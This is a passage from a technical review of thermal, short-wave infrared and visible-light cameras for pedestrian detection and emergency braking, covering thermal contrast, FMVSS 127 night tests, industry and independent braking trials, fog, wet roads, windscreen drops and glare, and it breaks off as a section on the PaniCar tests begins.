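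Jobert and colleagues calculated these ranges by averaging the confidence score over all targets and conditions, then noting where the average fell below 80%. A confident result for the cyclist could offset a weak one for the shorter woman, so the scores for some pedestrians may fall below 80% well before 140 metres. They did not report how often the network marked a pedestrian where there was none, an error that a low threshold makes more likely.

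Donà and colleagues also tested a production car with visible-light cameras as a baseline and simulated how thermal cameras would affect safety. They concluded that thermal cameras could significantly improve safety on rural roads if their resolution was high enough. This fits the stopping distances, since cars travel fast on those roads and there are few street lamps.

Lynred's engineers have also worked out how small a thermal camera could be and still support braking from 60 km/h. In *Automatic emergency braking*, Tinnes, Noir and colleagues (2024) propose a camera that would cost 100 dollars. Jobert and colleagues draw from that work a minimal design with 320 × 180 pixels, a pixel pitch of 8.5 micrometres and a 4.2-millimetre lens. A 1.8-metre person would span 20 pixels at 44 metres, almost exactly the stopping distance from 60 km/h. If 10 pixels are enough, as the trials suggest, the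 range doubles to 89 metres. That is still less than the 126 metres needed at 110 km/h with moderate braking, so a cheap camera designed for town speeds would lose much of the benefit that Donà and colleagues found on rural roads.

### When a person blends into the background

The range formula assumes that the person differs clearly from whatever is behind them. In a thermal image, that difference depends on the weather, the person's clothes and the background, any of which can remove it.

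Clothing hides heat because it insulates. Heat flows from the skin through the clothes, then through a thin layer of air around them, and the temperature drops across each in proportion to its resistance. The outer surface therefore settles at

surface temperature − air temperature = (skin temperature − air temperature) × air layer's resistance / (air layer's resistance + clothing's resistance)

If skin is at 33 °C and the air is at 0 °C, the outside of a thin shirt with half the thermal resistance of the air layer around it would be 22 °C warmer than the air. The outside of a thick coat with three times the resistance of the air layer would be only about 8 °C warmer, and wind would reduce that difference by thinning the layer. The face stays warm, but with the 13.6-millimetre lens, a head 23 centimetres tall is fewer than three pixels high at 100 metres.

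A difference of 8 °C is still 160 times the 0.05 °C that current sensors can register, so sensitivity is rarely the problem. Walls, parked cars and patches of road can easily differ from one another by several degrees, and a coat within that range is hard to distinguish from them by temperature.

Hot weather reduces the contrast even for someone lightly dressed. In air at 30 °C, the thin shirt is only 2 °C warmer than its surroundings. Jobert and colleagues ran one comparison on a hot summer day and found that a camera with smaller pixels and a shorter lens performed as well as the standard one. They regard such days as unrepresentative of the conditions in which emergency braking matters most. But people also walk along roads on warm evenings, and the US braking standard allows tests at air temperatures up to 40 °C.

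Backgrounds can also be warmer than people. Asphalt may reach 45 °C after an afternoon in the sun, and a pedestrian in front of it appears dark against the bright road. As the road cools in the evening, it reaches the temperature of the person's clothes, and for a while the two emit almost the same amount of infrared, which engineers call thermal crossover. A face, a jacket and a pair of trousers have different temperatures, so they usually disappear at different times, leaving the detector with only part of a figure. Radiators, exhausts and other heat sources can hide a person similarly.

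Image processing can make a weak thermal contrast weaker. Many systems reduce the sensor's thousands of levels to 256 shades of grey. If the scene spans 50 °C, each shade covers about 0.2 °C, so a person 1 °C warmer than the background differs from it by about five shades. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes*, describe heavy clothing and warm surfaces as cases in which this contrast becomes so small that the detector misses the person. They kept the original temperatures and gave their detector the temperature difference between each person and the immediate surroundings. Its mean average precision (mAP) was 0.022 higher than when they estimated the difference from the grey picture.

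However, control experiments by Zhang, Chen and colleagues make it doubtful that the temperatures themselves help to find people. When they replaced the true temperature differences with random values of similar spread, the score rose by a further 0.034. They conclude that the gain comes from disrupting the spatial pattern that the detector receives. Their results therefore suggest that keeping the temperatures is unlikely to recover a pedestrian who has lost contrast in the infrared image. A visible-light camera may still help in those conditions, because it can detect differences in colour, which don't depend on the road's temperature.

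### Pictures of people

Conversely, visible-light cameras can detect people who aren't there. A life-size photograph on a bus shelter reflects much the same pattern of light as a real person. In an example from Jobert and colleagues, a colour-image detector classified pedestrians shown on displays the same way as real ones.

A printed poster has nearly the same temperature all over, so the figure on it does not show up in a thermal image. Jobert and colleagues use this as an argument for combining the two cameras, but they show only one scene and give no rate for either error. A thermal camera can also miss a real person. Glass absorbs the infrared radiation people emit, so someone standing behind the glass of a bus shelter can be clearly visible to a colour camera but missing from the thermal image. Software that treated every figure without a heat signature as a poster would dismiss this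 person, who might be about to step into the road. Sensor fusion covers how a car should resolve such conflicts between the two images.

A car that mistakes a poster for a pedestrian and brakes hard may be hit from behind. The US standard includes two tests for unnecessary braking, in which the car drives at 80 km/h, once over a steel plate and once between two parked cars. Both tests take place in daylight, and neither includes a picture of a person.

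### What the US standard requires at night

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) is a US rule that requires AEB on new cars and light trucks of up to 4,536 kilograms. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued it in May 2024. For pedestrians, the system must work at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets three track tests in the dark, all with an adult mannequin:

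| Mannequin | Car's speed | Mannequin's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses from the right | 10 to 60 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Stands in the car's path, facing away | 10 to 55 km/h | 0 |
| Walks ahead of the car, in the same direction | 10 to 65 km/h | 5 km/h |

Light from sources other than the car must not exceed 0.2 lux, about the level under a full moon. Testers run each case with dipped headlamps and separately with main beams. The car must avoid any contact with the mannequin, without help from the driver.

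In the crossing test, the mannequin starts 4 metres to the right of the car's path and takes about 3 seconds to reach the middle. A car at 60 km/h covers about 50 metres in that time and needs 16 metres to stop when braking at 0.9 g. The software therefore has about 2 seconds to recognise a walking person, predict the collision and apply the brakes.

All of this happens within the reach of dipped headlamps. The standard can be hard to meet at night, but it doesn't require detection at the long range where thermal cameras have their clearest advantage, and it requires no pedestrian braking at 110 km/h. Two difficult cases, a child who emerges from behind parked cars and an adult who runs across from the left, appear only in the daylight tests. Testers don't work in rain or fog, and they avoid driving towards a low sun.

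Thermal cameras can barely distinguish an unheated mannequin from its surroundings, so a car that relies on a thermal camera might stop for a person but not for a mannequin. Teledyne FLIR recommends heated mannequins for future tests. These would test thermal cameras more fairly, but the result would depend on the temperature chosen. A mannequin heated to skin temperature all over would stand out much more than a person in a winter coat.

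### Braking tests with a thermal camera

Detecting a pedestrian is only useful if the car then stops. In July 2020, the thermal-camera maker FLIR, now Teledyne FLIR, hired the consultancy VSI Labs to test complete braking systems on a track in Michigan. Linder (2020) describes the tests in *Examination of Pedestrian Detection Systems*. VSI fitted a Ford Fusion with a thermal camera, a visible-light camera, radar and a neural network, and compared it with four 2019 models: a Tesla Model 3, a Subaru Forester, a BMW X7 and a Toyota Corolla. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards a soft dummy heated to resemble a person.

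VSI tested five cases. In the two daytime cases, an adult dummy wore white against a light background and then dark, oversized clothes. In the two night cases, a child dummy and then an adult dummy came out from behind a parked car. In the last case, an adult dummy crossed as the car left a dark tunnel and faced the rising sun. VSI repeated each case five times, or until the car had hit the dummy twice.

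VSI counted all 25 of the thermal car's runs as passes, including two in which the car touched the dummy without knocking it over. Under FMVSS 127, those two would count as failures. The other cars did well by day but badly at night or in glare, where VSI stopped 11 of their 12 series because the car had hit the dummy twice.

Linder gives the four production cars' daytime result as 42 passes in 50 runs, but four cars doing two cases five times each make only 40 runs. The total probably includes the thermal car's ten passes, which would leave 32 out of 40 for the others. In the glare test, the thermal car went first, at 7:15, with the sun about 12 degrees above the horizon, and the BMW went last, at 10:05, with the sun at about 40 degrees and very little glare. This order favoured the production cars, so it can't explain the thermal car's lead, but it means the other four can't be compared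 fairly with one another.

VSI and Teledyne FLIR repeated the test in 2024 with the scenarios from FMVSS 127. They compared the Ford, now fitted with a newer thermal camera, with three 2024 models that relied on radar, visible-light cameras or both. All four cars passed every daytime test. At night, the Ford passed every test and each of the others failed at least two, according to *Thermal imaging helps vehicle makers comply with U.S. standards* (2024), an article on the trade site Optics.org.

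Both test series show that a car with a thermal camera can stop for a warm dummy in the dark, but not how much of the improvement came from the camera. The Ford also differed from its rivals in radar, software, brakes and weight. Testing the same Ford with the thermal camera switched off would have been the obvious control. At 40 km/h, the speed of the 2020 tests, the car needs only 24 metres to stop even with moderate braking, so a long detection range can't have been decisive. A dummy behind a parked car is hidden from every camera until it steps out.

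VSI's research car may also have had an easier task, since it only had to stop for dummies. A manufacturer has to tune its system so that it hardly ever brakes without cause over millions of kilometres, which makes it slower to react to an ambiguous shape. Linder mentions that tests for false alarms had begun and would continue in 2021, but gives no results. Teledyne FLIR sells the cameras and took part in both series of tests, so a repeat by an independent laboratory that also counted false alarms would be stronger evidence.

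NHTSA's own tests in 2023 show that a thermal camera isn't essential to meet the standard. The agency tested five production cars, and the smallest and lightest, a Toyota Corolla Hybrid, passed every pedestrian test at the highest required speed. The other four each failed at least one night test with dipped headlamps. Weight may be part of the reason, because a heavier car can take longer to stop and so has to detect the pedestrian sooner.

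### Independent night tests

Organisations that don't sell cameras have also tested production cars, which did poorly at first but have improved quickly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, introduced a night test in 2022. Its *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, while more than half earned the lowest rating or no credit.

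The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, ran more recent tests for its *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). Its engineers drove cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy that crossed a closed track, by day and at night. According to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade journal, the cars avoided the dummy in 60% of the night tests, up from 0% in AAA's 2019 tests. They hit it in the other 40%, although at 40 km/h they could have stopped well within the reach of their headlamps.

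Recognition is therefore a bigger obstacle than range at such speeds, and tests with different clothing support this. In January 2025 the IIHS published tests of a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each approached a crossing dummy at 40 km/h with no street lighting, 10 lux on the crosswalk or the federally recommended 20 lux. The dummy's outfits included black clothing, white clothing, a reflective jacket and clothing with reflective strips. According to Zino's *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*, the CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the CX-5 in 88%. Neither slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips.

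The Forester stopped in time in every run but one, according to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025). In that run, the dummy wore reflective strips under 10 lux of street lighting, and the car still slowed by more than 80%. None of the three cars had a thermal camera, so the difference between them must come from their other sensors and their software.

These results don't follow the headlamp formula. If light were the only limit, reflective strips would make a pedestrian easier to detect, because they return far more headlamp light than cloth. One plausible explanation is that the strips appear as separate bright bars, perhaps saturated, while the body between them stays dark. A detector trained mostly on people in ordinary clothes might not recognise the bars as a person. The tests measured only how the cars braked, so they can't confirm this explanation.

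The amount of light alone also doesn't easily explain the CX-5's response to white clothing. The car slowed more for white clothing than for black, as expected from the formula, but slowed less as street lighting increased. Perhaps the lighting brightened the background and reduced its contrast with the white clothing.

AAA found similar inconsistency when it dressed its dummy in the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance crews wear. Depending on the car, the clothing's effect at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. A thermal camera doesn't rely on reflected headlamp light, so it could help even at short range, but nobody appears to have published an independent test of this.

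### Changes to the standard and a proposed delay

NHTSA amended FMVSS 127 in November 2024, granting parts of several petitions for reconsideration and clarifying some requirements (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). It amended the rule again that December. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), litigation and a freeze on new regulations then left carmakers unsure whether the rule would take effect and in what form.

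On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency justifies the delay with preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected.

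This is compatible with AAA's finding of rapid progress, because AAA tested at 40 km/h, while the standard goes up to 65 km/h at night and allows no contact. In a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), the US campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the extension "an unnecessary delay". The group also found the extension hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the introduction of autonomous vehicles, which rely on automatic braking.

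The extension is still a proposal, despite the title of NHTSA's announcement. The agency is accepting comments for 60 days after publication in the Federal Register and has asked for data on unnecessary braking and on whether carmakers can meet the requirements. The 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the change.

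## Road surface, rain, fog and glare

A car that detects a pedestrian in time still needs grip to stop. From 60 km/h, it needs 32 metres to stop on a dry road but about 158 metres on ice that allows braking at only 0.1 g. If a camera recognised the ice early enough, the car could slow down beforehand.

### Lane markings and debris

Most lane markings are pale paint or plastic topped with small glass beads that reflect headlamp light back toward the vehicle, as road signs do. A visible-light camera records the markings' brightness and colour. In the United States, yellow lines separate opposing traffic and white lines separate lanes going in the same direction. Near-infrared (NIR) and short-wave infrared (SWIR) images usually show the lines too, but yellow and white tend to look alike in them.

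Li and colleagues report that lane markings usually don't show up in thermal images. White paint stays a little cooler than asphalt in the sun, so a line may appear faintly on a bright afternoon, but it fades after sunset, as the print on a sign does.

Rain makes markings harder to detect at night because a film of water covers the beads and sends much of the headlamp light forwards, away from the car. Snow hides the markings in all four bands. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) describes a lane-keeping system that oversteered a car as it skidded on a snowy motorway. At that time, General Motors prohibited drivers from using its Super Cruise system on slippery roads.

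Debris is difficult to detect partly because object detectors are trained on a fixed list of classes, which rarely includes a strip of torn tyre. It is also small. By the lens formula given earlier, an object 15 centimetres high at 50 metres spans about four pixels in the colour camera that Jobert and colleagues used, and about three in their thermal camera. Black rubber on black asphalt has little contrast in visible light. A thermal camera may pick out a fragment that has just come off a hot tyre, but the fragment soon cools.

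### Wet roads

Wet asphalt looks darker than dry asphalt, which Shah and colleagues attribute to reflections inside the water. Some of the light that the asphalt scatters upwards strikes the underside of the water's surface and bounces back down, so the asphalt can absorb more of it.

Once the water forms a smooth film, it also acts as a mirror. The film reflects about 2% of visible light when seen from directly above, but far more at shallow angles. For a camera 1.4 metres above the road, it reflects about 43% of the light at a point 10 metres ahead and about 75% at 30 metres. On the road far ahead, the camera therefore records mostly upside-down reflections of headlamps, traffic lights and sky, which can hide lane markings or look like extra lamps.

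Light waves can vibrate in different directions, and at 10 metres water reflects about 53% of light that vibrates horizontally and about 32% of light that vibrates vertically. A camera with polarising filters can measure this difference, which helps to identify water. *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction Interval Estimation* (2023) lists this as one optical method for monitoring roads, alongside infrared spectroscopy, which compares how strongly a surface reflects different infrared wavelengths.

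### How infrared can separate water from ice

Clear ice and water are both almost transparent to visible light, so a thin layer of either shows mainly the asphalt beneath. In SWIR they absorb strongly, with a peak near 1.45 micrometres for water and near 1.5 for ice. For a layer seen from above, the share of light that survives the trip down and back is

share remaining = e^(−2 × absorption coefficient × thickness)

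At 1.45 micrometres, water's absorption coefficient is about 3 per millimetre. Light reflected from the road crosses a water film twice, so about 55% remains after a film 0.1 millimetres thick and about 5% after one of 0.5 millimetres. A sensor can therefore distinguish water, ice and dry asphalt by comparing a wavelength near 1.45 micrometres, one near 1.5 and one that both water and ice absorb only weakly. Snow is bright in visible light but dark near 1.5 micrometres.

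An ordinary SWIR camera can't make this comparison because it adds up all the light from about 0.9 to 1.7 micrometres. It would show a wet patch as a somewhat darker grey, which could also be fresh asphalt. The camera needs a filter for each wavelength, and probably its own lamp, because water vapour in the air removes much of the sunlight near 1.4 micrometres. At a shallow angle, much of the lamp's light would bounce off the water's surface without entering it. Measuring straight down is easier, but it gives no warning of ice further ahead.

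Hyperspectral cameras, which record dozens of narrow wavelength bands, could in principle identify ice across a whole scene. Shah and colleagues checked 216 commercial hyperspectral and related cameras and found none certified for the automotive temperature range of −40 to 85 °C. They also found no driving dataset recorded beyond NIR by a hyperspectral camera that captures the whole image at once. Without such data, developers can't train or test an ice detector that uses the absorption near 1.5 micrometres.

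A thermal camera shows how cold the road surface appears, which is useful but doesn't prove there is ice. A dry road at −5 °C has none, and a salted road at the same temperature may be wet. Freezing water stays at 0 °C until it has all turned to ice, so a reading of 0 °C can mean water, ice or a mixture. The reading may also be wrong by a few degrees, since a camera can detect tiny differences within a scene without measuring absolute temperature accurately. At shallow angles, smooth water and ice also reflect radiation from the sky, and a clear sky is much colder than the road, so the surface can appear colder than it is.

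### Measured results on wet and snowy roads

Many published accuracy figures come from visible-light cameras beside the road. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) reviews two systems, from 2011 and 2020, that combined roadside images with weather-station data. Both exceeded 90% accuracy in separating dry, wet, icy and snowy roads. Because the stations add information that a camera does not have, these figures do not measure the accuracy of images alone. Another group reached at least 97% accuracy in separating dry, snowy, and wet or slushy roads, but on validation images, which developers commonly use to choose between versions of a model.

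A simpler test in the same review used 1,000 images from New York State's road cameras. The model correctly classified 75% of the snow images and 95% of the others. If 5% of all images showed snow, the model would flag about 38 of the 50 snow images in every 1,000 and about 48 of the 950 others, so more than half of its warnings would be false. The chance of a crash was still 61% higher when the model flagged snow.

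One label for a whole image may also be too coarse for a car. *Road Surface Friction Estimation for Winter Conditions Utilising General Visual Features* (2024) notes that grip varies within a single winter image because of tyre tracks in the snow and differences in water depth. It describes an earlier system that labelled each image by whichever condition covered the most pixels. If two bare tracks ran through a snowy lane, that system would label the image as snow, even though a car in the tracks would be driving on asphalt. The car would then lose grip if it left the tracks to change lanes.

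### Fog in each band

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera and scatter other light toward it, which adds a pale haze to the image. They absorb a negligible amount of visible light, but they absorb substantial thermal infrared radiation and emit their own at about the temperature of the air. A warm pedestrian therefore appears cooler to a thermal camera and stands out less from the background.

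Engineers describe the density of fog by its meteorological optical range, or visibility, which is the distance over which a beam of visible light falls to 5% of its original strength. It follows that

share of light remaining = 0.05^(distance / visibility)

With a visibility of 50 metres, 5% of the light from an object 50 metres away arrives unscattered, but only 0.25% from one at 100 metres.

How much better infrared does depends on the size of the droplets. What matters is the ratio of a droplet's circumference to the wavelength. If the ratio is well below 1, the wave passes with little scattering. Above about 3, the droplet scatters strongly, and a somewhat longer wavelength brings little benefit. The table gives the ratio for four droplet sizes:

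| Droplet diameter in micrometres | Visible (0.55) | SWIR (1.6) | Thermal (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 11 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 34 | 12 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 91 | 31 | 5.0 |

A thermal camera has a large advantage in fog with droplets of 1 or 2 micrometres, but loses most of that advantage when the droplets reach 16 micrometres. A short-wave infrared (SWIR) camera has an advantage only when the droplets are smallest. Radiation fog, which forms when the ground cools on a clear night, usually has smaller droplets than advection fog, which forms when moist air moves over a colder surface.

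However, droplet size can vary within the same type of fog. The French public institute Cerema produces radiation and advection fog in a test chamber. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) gives mean droplet diameters there of 2 micrometres for radiation fog and 6 for advection fog. *All-Weather Drone Vision* (2025) reports droplets of about 1 micrometre in radiation fog, and two common sizes in advection fog, about 1.6 and 16 micrometres.

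Computer models give conflicting results for thermal cameras in fog, probably because they are based on different droplets. FLIR's *Can Thermal Imaging See Through Fog and Rain?* summarises a 2004 model for aircraft, which used an object 10 °C warmer than its background. When the visual range was 610 metres, a thermal camera detected the object about four times as far away as the eye did. When it was 305 or 92 metres, there was virtually no difference. By contrast, *Optimising observing strategies for monitoring animals using drone-mounted thermal infrared cameras* (2018) calculated that even very dense fog, which scatters half the visible light within about a metre, has little effect on thermal radiation.

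If the aircraft model is right, a thermal camera's advantage is greatest when drivers can already see far enough to stop. A driver who can see 610 metres has far more than the 126 metres needed to stop from 110 km/h with moderate braking. When visibility falls to 92 metres, extra range would prevent collisions, but the thermal camera no longer provides it. FLIR sells thermal cameras, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate this limit.

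Chamber tests give a more favourable result at short distances. For *Analysis of Thermal Imaging Performance under Extreme Foggy Conditions* (2022), Rivera Velázquez, Khoudour and colleagues filmed a pedestrian and a parked electric car with four thermal cameras while visibility varied from 10 to 160 metres. They judged the two cameras with the narrowest fields of view suitable for detecting objects when visibility was at least 13 metres. With those cameras, an object detector not retrained for thermal images found the pedestrian in at least 90% of cases.

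The pedestrian was never more than 25 metres away, though. The thermal result is still impressive, because at that distance and a visibility of 13 metres, only about 0.3% of visible light would arrive unscattered. But a car that detects someone at 25 metres can stop in time with moderate braking only if it is travelling at about 41 km/h or less. Some of the researchers work for Adasky, which made the cameras.

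### SWIR in fog and rain

SWIR cameras have a smaller advantage in fog, as the table of droplet sizes suggests. In *All-Weather Drone Vision*, when advection fog reduced visibility to 40 metres, a SWIR camera revealed objects that were barely perceptible in visible light. At 20 metres or less, both images turned almost completely white. The camera's maker took part in this study too.

Mehra, Riffard and colleagues (2025), in *Would SWIR modality help for detection and segmentation in harsh weather conditions?*, compared a colour camera with two SWIR cameras in Cerema's chamber. The scene contained one person and one car, and the researchers changed only the weather. These are the shares of the two objects that one detector found, across all the images in each sequence:

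| Camera | Clear | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| SWIR, quantum dots | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| SWIR, indium gallium arsenide | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Both SWIR cameras kept working longer than the colour camera as the fog thickened. But over the whole fog sequence, the better SWIR camera led the colour camera by only 7 detections out of 174, and that lead may come from image processing, because the researchers increased the contrast of the SWIR images but not the colour images. Before this step, the indium gallium arsenide camera had scored 0.45 in fog. On the other hand, the detector had been trained on colour images, which favoured the colour camera.

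Raindrops are typically a millimetre or more across, hundreds of times larger than even thermal wavelengths, so falling rain scatters all four bands about equally. How far a camera can see depends on drop size as well as the amount of rain. In the same chamber, visibility improved when heavier rain began, because the heavier rain had fewer, larger drops.

### Drops on the windscreen

A water drop on the windscreen is transparent to visible light and bends it like a small extra lens, which distorts a visible-light camera's picture. The drop is opaque in the thermal band, so it blocks some of the radiation heading for a thermal camera's lens, but the rest still forms a sharp image that is only a little weaker.

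Jobert and colleagues tested this with their demonstration windscreen. They laid it facing upwards so drops would stay in place, used a reflector to make the cameras' view horizontal, and placed a single drop in front of the pedestrian. Without a drop, the detector's confidence exceeded 95% in both images. With drops larger than about 3 millimetres, confidence in the visible-light image fell below the required 80%, while confidence in the thermal image stayed above that threshold at every size tested. A drop of about 6 millimetres reduced the thermal camera's signal by only about 10%.

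Part of this difference comes from the lenses. The colour camera's lens has an opening 2.3 millimetres wide, so a 3-millimetre drop can cover all of it. The thermal lens has a 13.6-millimetre opening, and the same drop covers less than 5% of its area. A colour camera with a larger lens might therefore cope better, and a thermal camera with a smaller one might do worse. If its proportions stayed the same, the cheap design with a 4.2-millimetre lens would have an opening 4.2 millimetres wide, and a 3-millimetre drop could cover up to half its area.

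The researchers conclude that the thermal camera would remain reliable however hard it rained and however often the glass was cleaned, but a test with a single drop can't establish that. They also sprayed the windscreen with water, and the thermal image stayed sharp, but the spray left separate drops with gaps between them. A continuous film of water just a tenth of a millimetre thick would absorb nearly all thermal radiation. According to the drone study, condensation on the lens can seriously degrade a thermal image for the same reason.

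### Fitting a thermal camera behind glass

The simplest way to avoid the windscreen is to mount the thermal camera in the bumper. It collects more dirt there, and a parked car directly ahead can block its view. It is also in a different place from the colour camera behind the windscreen, so software has to correct for the difference in viewpoint before combining the two images.

Jobert and colleagues instead drilled a hole in the black band at the top of the windscreen, beside the colour camera's opening, and sealed a one-inch disc of infrared-transparent material into it. A hard coating on the outside repels water and resists abrasion. With the disc in place, the infrared camera kept 84.2% of its signal. A 6-millimetre water drop would reduce that to about 76%, which is ample for detecting a pedestrian several degrees warmer than the background, but the loss could matter when the contrast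 is weak.

How to clean the disc is the main unsolved design choice. A wiper can cross the disc only if the disc is almost perfectly flush with the glass, since a raised edge would damage the blade. The researchers use their drop results to argue for a simpler method, such as a coating or contactless cleaning. Staff from Lynred and the glassmaker Saint-Gobain took part in the research, so an independent test in winter spray and road salt would be valuable.

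### When SWIR detects more than colour

After their chamber tests, Mehra and colleagues compared SWIR and colour in a larger set of images from real roads. Colour had a higher mean average precision (mAP) overall, at 0.437 against 0.365 for SWIR, as the earlier table shows. Its lead was clearest under cloud, narrower in sun and rain, and uncertain in snow.

The researchers then searched about 100,000 pairs of images for cases in which SWIR did better. Three sets of detectors voted on each pair. A vote went to SWIR if the detectors found something in the SWIR image that they missed in the colour image, and nothing the other way round. The search could not decide 61.5% of the pairs, because each image contained detections that the other lacked or because the votes conflicted. The rest divided as follows:

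| Votes required | Colour better | SWIR better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 14,596 | 10,344 | 13,358 |
| Two | 8,514 | 4,945 | 24,839 |
| Three | 3,649 | 1,668 | 32,981 |

Colour led under every rule, and its lead grew from 1.4 to 1 with one vote to 2.2 to 1 with three. The researchers next inspected the pairs that favoured SWIR, removed false detections and near-duplicates, and kept 532. These fell into four overlapping groups. The table shows the share of labelled objects that the detectors found in each:

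| Condition | Colour | SWIR |
|---|---|---|
| Glare on the windscreen | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Water drops on the windscreen | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Low contrast with the background | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Distant vehicles | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Both findings can be true because rare conditions barely affect an average. If glare occurs in 1% of images, raising the detection rate in those images from 0.33 to 0.72 adds only 0.004 to the overall rate. But when a car leaves a tunnel into low sun, that improvement could determine whether the car brakes for the vehicle ahead.

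But the 532 pairs exaggerate the advantage of SWIR, because the researchers chose them for showing that advantage. Suppose that two equally good cameras each miss 20% of cars at random. The first camera will find a car that the second misses in 16% of cases. Someone who collected only those cases would score the first camera at 100% and the second at 0%. Mehra and colleagues reduced this problem by scoring the pairs with two detectors that had not voted, the same two that gave colour its overall lead. That guards against the quirks of the voting detectors, but the scenes still favour SWIR, and the researchers didn't assemble a matching set that favours colour.

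The finding that short-wave infrared (SWIR) helps in the four conditions is more convincing than the size of the gaps, since each benefit has a plausible physical cause. For example, haze particles scatter SWIR less than visible light, and a dark coat may reflect SWIR differently from the wall behind it. In the low-contrast group, the average precision for people rose from 0.138 to 0.298. These results do not show how much a SWIR camera would help on an ordinary journey. The researchers chose the 800 images behind the overall scores to include rare classes and gave each of the four kinds of weather an equal share.

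A sequence of about 200 images from one tunnel avoids some of this selection because it includes moments that favoured each camera. As the car entered, the colour camera briefly showed both vehicles ahead while the SWIR camera showed only one. Near the exit, glare saturated the colour image and its detections fell sharply, but the SWIR camera still showed both vehicles. Sunlight also contains SWIR, so glare can affect a SWIR camera too. The SWIR camera's advantage may depend partly on exposure time and dynamic range, and a colour camera that handled bright light better might still have shown the vehicles.

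## Glare and flashing lights in visible-light cameras

The glare at the tunnel exit saturated the colour image. A bright light can also hide objects far from it in the image, because the lens spreads some of the light over other pixels and the camera's automatic exposure may darken the whole scene.

### How a bright light hides a pedestrian

In the colour camera that Jobert and colleagues used, a headlamp 15 centimetres wide spans only about four pixels at 50 metres. The saturated patch around it is usually larger, because every lens blurs light slightly and a strong lamp saturates even the faint edges of the blur. The patch hides any person whose image falls inside it.

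Flare affects pixels farther from the lamp. Dust on the windscreen, scratches and small lens flaws scatter light into a pale veil, often with streaks. Light bouncing between lens surfaces also forms ghosts, which are coloured discs or polygons that a detector may mistake for real lamps.

A small example shows what the veil does to a pedestrian in a dark coat in front of a pale wall. Suppose that a pixel on the wall collects 1,000 electrons and one on the coat collects 600. The contrast, taken here as the difference divided by the wall's value, is 40%. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel's reading varies by about the square root of its count, or 32 electrons for the wall. The difference of 400 is 13 times this noise. Now let the veil add 3,000 electrons to both pixels, or let the camera cut its exposure time to a quarter, or both:

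| Situation | Wall | Coat | Contrast | Difference divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No glare | 1,000 | 600 | 40% | 13 |
| Shorter exposure only | 250 | 150 | 40% | 6 |
| Veil only | 4,000 | 3,600 | 10% | 6 |
| Veil and shorter exposure | 1,000 | 900 | 10% | 3 |

Software can subtract an even veil of glare and restore the original contrast, but the noise from the extra photons remains. A detector can still find a large figure in a noisy image because it combines many pixels, but a distant pedestrian covers few pixels and is harder to detect. If the glare saturates the pixels of both an object and its background, subtraction can't restore the contrast.

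Automatic exposure also reacts late, so the first images after the car leaves a dark tunnel may be far too bright. A flashing light can cause the same error repeatedly if the camera lengthens its exposure between flashes and is still using the long exposure when the next flash comes.

### What better sensors and lenses can do

A wide dynamic range keeps more pixels below saturation. A low sun might have a brightness of 500 million candelas per square metre and a dark coat in the shade about 80, a ratio of roughly 6 million to one. According to its specifications, Sony's automotive sensor can capture both in a single image, but not while it is correcting for flickering LED lamps.

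Light scattered by the lens and windscreen sets a second limit. Suppose the camera's view is 60 degrees wide and 45 degrees high, and the lens and windscreen scatter 1% of the sun's light evenly over the picture. The scattered light forms a veil with a brightness of about 400 candelas per square metre, five times that of the coat. The sensor can measure the veil and the coat together without saturating, but no sensor can separate the scattered photons from those that came from the coat.

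Lens coatings weaken the ghosts. An uncoated glass surface reflects about 4% of the light that strikes it, and a good coating can reduce that to about 0.5%. A ghost needs two such reflections, so the coating cuts its light from 0.16% of the source's to 0.0025%, a factor of 64. A ghost of the low sun described above would still have a brightness of 12,500 candelas per square metre if it were as sharp as the sun's own image. Most ghosts are blurred over a larger area and dimmer, but they can remain visible beside a dark coat. Coatings inside the lens don't reduce the light scattered by dust on the windscreen. Hot objects can also produce false shapes in thermal lenses.

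### The PaniCar tests

Emergency lights add flare that changes from one image to the next. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured how object detectors respond to this flare. They started from 16 documented crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, hit parked emergency vehicles.

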